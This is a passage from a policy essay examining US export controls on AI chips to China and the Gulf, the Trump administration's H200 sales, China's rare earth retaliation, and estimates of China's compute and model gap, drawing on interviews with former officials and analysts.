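The other part of AI chip diplomacy was deciding which countries could buy American chips, and on what terms. The Biden administration set general terms in its AI diffusion rule. Estevez did not like all the rule's details but thought it "laid out a good methodology". In countries that had an agreement with the United States, companies that had passed American vetting could buy more chips than they were likely to need in the near future. Separate terms applied to the hyperscalers, the American companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

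He would keep the conditions on large purchases, which required buyers to protect their data centres against hackers and intruders and to follow rules on who could use the chips remotely. He said the rule's main purpose, even for the Middle East, was never to reduce the number of chips sold. That description is generous, since the rule restricted exports to many countries. In June 2026 he said the rule was still on the books, though unenforced.

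The Trump administration has instead made separate deals, including with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Estevez did not object to large sales there if the agreements contained rules on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access, but he did not say whether they did. He was less worried about the Gulf states passing chips on to China than about Chinese companies using them remotely. War has since added another problem, because data centres seem to be among Iran's targets, and he suspected that chip purchases were no longer a priority for many governments in the region.

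A general rule and a set of bilateral deals could impose the same safeguards. But every buyer can see the same conditions in a published rule, while each deal has to be checked separately, and a president who wants an agreement for other reasons can accept weaker safeguards.

### Koizumi on Nvidia and the missing process

Kei Koizumi, who was principal deputy director of the White House science office under Biden and a key architect of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, made a related complaint about process. He told The Wire China in early 2026 that the export control system exists to assess technologies case by case, and that the Trump administration had waived this assessment when it let Nvidia sell the H200. He called the decision "an abdication of responsibility for national security" but allowed that it "might end up being the right decision". He objected that nobody had gathered the evidence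 to find out.

Koizumi said the diffusion rule came at the end of Biden's term partly because careful assessment takes time and intelligence. By then the administration had no time left to put the rule into practice, and its successor could decline to enforce it.

Koizumi also criticized Trump's AI Action Plan, which aims to sell the American AI "stack", meaning chips, software and related technology, around the world. In his view, the plan lifts the restraints on American AI companies and uses government resources to help them dominate globally. He thought this could backfire if they sold to Chinese companies that later outcompeted them. The diffusion rule would also have let large numbers of chips go abroad, so the two administrations differed more over the conditions for exports than over whether to allow them.

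Koizumi blamed much of the change on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Trump's White House often and gave money towards its new ballroom, which Koizumi called "money well spent". The company also agreed to give the government 25% of its revenue from the sales to China. Koizumi described the result as a "crony capitalist economy" and said no single company had had such influence even in Trump's first term.

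His evidence shows that Huang had access and that Nvidia got what it wanted, but not that one caused the other. Estevez had a simpler explanation, that Trump is "a transactional guy". When they left office, he and his colleagues had named looser controls as one of the greatest risks. Nvidia also had plenty of access to Biden's White House, so access alone doesn't explain why only Trump let it sell the chip. One of its vice-presidents sat on Biden's science advisory council, and its representatives were "all over" the building. Koizumi, who never met Huang there, considered this normal.

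### How China answered

Sullivan argues that a small yard also limits retaliation. By leaving most trade alone, Washington showed that it could escalate but was choosing not to, which gave Beijing a reason to be careful. He says this worked. China restricted exports of germanium and gallium, two metals used in chipmaking, but the effect was "quite manageable". Trump then opened with tariffs that reached 145% and "communicated no restraint", so China retaliated hard with controls on rare earth exports. Estevez also attributes those controls to the tariffs. He says the chip controls played no part, because China would have responded to them directly at the time if it had wanted to.

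Campbell's interview supports the first part of this story but suggests other reasons for China's caution. Beijing had refused to engage with Washington until a few months before he spoke to Davis in 2023. Campbell said Chinese officials were now raising American and allied technology policy prominently and trying to get it softened, which he took as a sign that the measures were probably effective. He also mentioned China's slowing economy, foreign investors' wariness and a likely meeting between Xi and Biden later that year. These might have led Beijing to avoid a fight over chips however broad the American controls were.

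China's response also became harsher before Trump returned. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a 2024 Chinese notice barred, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. It also banned dual-use exports to American military users. China has suspended the minerals clause until 27 January 2027, but the military ban is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Sullivan can fairly call this milder than what followed in 2025, but China still retaliated directly and in kind, as Estevez says it would have done had it wanted to.

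The tariff explanation fits the first round of China's rare earth controls much better than the second. China introduced controls in April 2025, the month of Trump's largest tariff increases, and widened them dramatically in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October round came right after the affiliates rule, an export control. When Berman brought up that timing, he asked only whether Estevez had considered such a rule himself, so Estevez never had to explain the timing.

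The truce that followed also links the two, since China's pause on the October measures and the American pause on the affiliates rule both run until 10 January 2027. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that the two governments extended a series of such pauses after a video call between trade officials. The bargain also covers tariffs and port fees, so the affiliates rule can't be the only cause of the October measures, but Beijing evidently considered it worth bargaining over. Estevez told a Covington audience in January that he expected no significant changes to American export controls that year because of the deal between Trump and Xi (Covington, 2026). He would rather keep such controls out of trade talks, though he accepts that governments also negotiate away security measures in arms control.

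His most important concession is that China "certainly learned the playbook of chokepoints from looking at what we were doing". The October 2025 rules applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China's rare earth controls had never reached that far before. The April 2025 licensing rules, which cover seven other elements, remain in force.

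Estevez's checklist covered how China would respond to each control, and by that measure the chip controls may have seemed to have few drawbacks. It didn't cover what China would learn from the whole series and use years later in a dispute about something else. Sullivan told Davis that the administration foresaw that China might restrict rare earths and took steps to build up supplies elsewhere, "but we didn't get the job done."

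## Whether the chip controls work, and the case for selling

Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls in a Washington Post essay in January 2023. He thought it plausible that they would keep China from getting frontier AI, the most advanced models, and give the United States a big lead. In May 2026 he told The Wire China that the controls had slowed China only a little. "They're six months behind. That's it," he said.

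Sullivan also puts the gap at six months, so the disagreement is mainly about what the controls were for. Mallaby had hoped they would stop China, while Estevez never expected a huge gap. By Estevez's standard, six months could count as a success, but he would still have to show that the gap would have been smaller without the controls.

Mallaby's trip to China also changed his mind about whether it was worth discussing AI safety with the Chinese, which is a separate question from whether the chip controls work. Friends who had served under Biden had told him there was no point, because the Chinese had no memory like America's of the Cuban Missile Crisis and saw technology as the source of their growth. On his book tour, people kept raising safety before he did, but his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

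Mallaby wants the US and Chinese governments to agree on an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Deterrence could manage their rivalry, as it did in the Cold War, but it would not stop criminals and terrorists from using powerful "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Under his plan, each government would review models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would keep the most dangerous ones from becoming open-weight. Other countries would have to follow because none has an independent supply of the technology. He would keep the chip controls for now and consider loosening them to get the deal.

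Mallaby himself raised two friends' objections. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thinks a treaty can define a nuclear weapon much more easily than an unacceptable use of AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council, expects China's shortage of chips to matter more as AI needs more compute. A further objection is that Beijing might not concede much to have the controls lifted if they achieve as little as Mallaby says. His best answer is that the controls have badly disrupted some of China's most important companies, even though they have not stopped its AI.

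### What the controls are up against

Kyle Chan, then a researcher at Princeton, told The Wire China in June 2025 that outsiders exaggerate how centrally Beijing runs its industrial policy. Beijing sets goals, but local governments supply much of the money and compete to build up their own companies. Much of that money is wasted. Chan described "amateur hour" investments by officials who know little about an industry, including data centres that make no sense. He also described price wars that leave companies too little profit to pay for research. But the surviving skills spread to related industries. Makers of electric cars, batteries, sensors and drones share suppliers, and some companies work in several of these fields.

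A system like this is hard to hold back by blocking one company, because others are already trying different approaches. But the system has limits. Chips have been a priority for decades, and although China has caught up a great deal in older types, Chan still saw a huge gap at the cutting edge. He thought China might be a decade or more behind in EUV lithography machines.

Chan supports the controls and wants better enforcement. He doesn't know how well they will work in the long run, but thinks Americans would regret not having tried. He worries that an American ban forces private companies to switch to Chinese chips, which Beijing has often had trouble persuading them to do. Beijing wants electric-car makers, for example, to switch from the German supplier Infineon.

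### The case for selling

Chan's worry is the best starting point for the case for selling, although he does not make that case himself. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with worse ones, and its engineers will keep writing software for Nvidia's. Huawei then loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve, while Washington keeps the power to cut off supplies later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security under Trump, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

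Estevez told The Wire China that the argument for selling chips to keep China dependent on them is "specious". He said China has shown since its Made in China 2025 plan that it learns a technology, undercuts the foreign sellers and takes over the market, so it would depend on American chips only until it could do without them. In his view, a Chinese model running on American chips is already "a Chinese stack".

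Advocates of selling also say that Chinese revenue would fund American research. Estevez answered this only by quoting Raimondo's remark that "Democracy is good for business." A better answer is that Nvidia loses little by giving up a Chinese sale if another customer is waiting for the same chip. The advocates' argument is stronger when factories have spare capacity.

Chips could also help to win a trade deal. Larry Kudlow, who directed the National Economic Council in Trump's first term and worked on the Phase One trade deal with China, told The Wire China that Trump thinks his personal relationship with Xi can produce agreements (*Larry Kudlow on Trump, Xi, Putin and the future of global trade*, 2025). He called Trump "a trade hawk", but one who is keen to make deals.

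Kudlow himself had doubts. He found Trump's diplomacy "a little too personalized", since leaders act on their national interests. He complained that China had ignored the Phase One deal once Covid came and Trump lost the election, and he thought Trump had grown more sceptical of China. Four months later Trump agreed to the H200 sale, and the bureau's announcement mentions no Chinese commitment in return. The Phase One experience is a good reason to get something from Beijing before selling chips, because Washington can't take them back.

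The government also has to weigh such economic gains against the security risks. Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury secretary, felt that he gave the economic side too little time. Most of The Wire China's *Janet Yellen on the challenges of dealing with China, Trump and Biden* (2025) is behind the paywall, but Davis later told Sullivan that she had complained of being cut out of presidential decisions on economic issues with China, and had said that Biden held very few meetings with his advisers on matters such as tariffs. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scott Bessent Brutalizes His Biden-Era Predecessor After She Invokes China*, she also criticised the Trump administration's trade policies and said that Scott Bessent, her successor, had "succeeded in undoing everything that was a priority of mine".

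Sullivan told The Wire China that Yellen and Biden had a "robust back and forth" about tariffs in several Oval Office meetings he attended. He thought it fairer to say that the administration deliberated for too many years and changed little. He added that the Treasury had "an important voice" on technology controls, but did not specify what it had said about chips.

### Why Sullivan and Estevez would have refused

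Sullivan thinks a lack of compute is China's biggest obstacle in frontier AI, so he sees selling the H200 as "solving China's problem for it". Davis raised DeepSeek, whose impressive model many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Sullivan replied that DeepSeek's chief executive would name compute as his main constraint. He also argued that Beijing campaigns against the controls because they work. Beijing's opposition is weaker evidence, since it would object to controls that hurt its companies even if they didn't slow its AI.

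Estevez said Chinese developers have to link together more of their weaker chips, with worse software, and use more power and money to get the same result. He said DeepSeek's recent work on Huawei chips had more to do with inference (running a finished model) than with training. He described the H200 as "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

Estevez was not very worried about smuggling, because he doubted that it could supply chips in the volume China needs. "A little drip here, a little drip there," he said. BIS has only two export enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, but he thought smuggled chips should be stopped before they got there. He was more worried about remote access. A Chinese company can legally rent time on restricted chips in a data centre abroad, and he wants to close that gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports his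 view that remote access is the bigger concern. It finds that most of China's compute comes from domestic companies and from chips rented over the cloud, though smuggling still plays a "non-negligible role".

### The H200 sale

Trump announced the sale on 8 December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms from 15 January. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse such licences. They now judge each application separately, for chips up to a set level of processing performance and memory speed. The limits let in the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

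- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the chip to China will be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

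The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company can get the chips more easily for a data centre in China than for one abroad. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

Washington approved far more chips than Beijing let in. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31% were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. McGuire said this cast doubt on whether the department had done any serious security review. The Information reported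 that Kessler pushed his staff to approve the exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). If so, Koizumi's complaint about the missing process applies to the individual licences as well as the original decision. The department says its rule imposes significant extra security requirements.

In August, China began to admit H200s under its own case-by-case licences, but it made companies keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive,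 said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

Beijing's reluctance weakens the dependence argument most. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government held back most of them to reduce its reliance on American technology. Sullivan feared the sale would solve China's compute problem, but because of Beijing's reluctance it has not yet done so. The chips in Hong Kong could still change that if Beijing let them in.

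### How much compute China has

The estimates all show that China has far less compute than the United States, but they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI traced chips through customs records for an explorer listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the group estimated companies' chip holdings. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute China can use.

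| Estimate | China's share of AI compute | What it counts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 10%, against 72% for the United States | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | Does not show who uses the chips |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies own | Leaves out smuggled and rented chips |
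| ChinaTalk | About an eighth | Chinese-made, imported, rented and smuggled chips | Very uncertain: equal to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million Nvidia H100s |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that a company may build data centres outside its home country, so ownership doesn't show where the chips are.

The gap is also large between individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

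None of these figures shows how much compute China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies' share has fallen, as Sullivan would expect, but it would also have fallen if American companies had simply spent more. He would lose his main evidence if China's share rose sharply while the controls stayed in force.

### How close its models are

The six-month figure is a judgement that Sullivan and Mallaby share, not a measurement. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Percentage points don't convert directly into months, and the figure doesn't explain how China caught up. But nearly all the narrowing happened while the controls were in force, which helps Mallaby's case.

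Distillation is another possible explanation for China's progress. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Mallaby told The Wire China that the heads of Western AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, are wary of China partly because of distillation. He isn't sure it is stealing, but he describes it as taking intellectual property for commercial and possibly geopolitical ends. He didn't estimate how much of China's progress it explains.

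If distillation explains most of Chinese companies' progress, the narrow gap shows that they are good at following American companies, and compute could still decide who leads. Chip controls also do little to stop distillation. McGuire expects the controls to matter more if American companies make copying harder by restricting access to their best models.

Both sides can check their views against his prediction. If distillation became much harder and the gap then grew to a year or more, Mallaby would have good reason to return to his 2023 view. If the gap stayed at six months, and Chinese companies were not making up the difference with rented or smuggled chips, Sullivan and McGuire would have to accept that compute matters less than they thought.

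### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market. Nvidia's share of the AI chips sold for Chinese data centres fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) adds that processors other than GPUs, the type Nvidia makes, outsold GPUs in that half, with 1.016 million units, most of them Chinese. However, unit counts don't reflect differences in chip performance. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work.

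These market shares cannot show what caused the change, because both governments have kept Nvidia's chips out. Estevez says China would have put the same effort into self-sufficiency without the controls. Beijing held back the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell it, which partly supports him. But by then China had been under the controls for more than three years and may have learned from them not to rely on American suppliers. Estevez also doesn't address Chan's point, which was about Chinese companies that would have kept buying foreign chips if they could.

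The controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, hold Huawei back. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit the main ways it could expand. This is a forecast about one company, but it suggests that American policy has given Huawei customers while limiting what it can make for them. The most coherent case for selling would therefore keep the equipment controls and loosen only those on finished chips.

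Estevez would give up a control once China could match the product it blocks. Advocates of selling would have to reconsider if Chinese companies could import H200s freely and still chose Huawei. If those companies dropped Huawei instead, Estevez would have to take the dependence argument more seriously. Beijing has so far limited imports, so nobody knows which they would choose.
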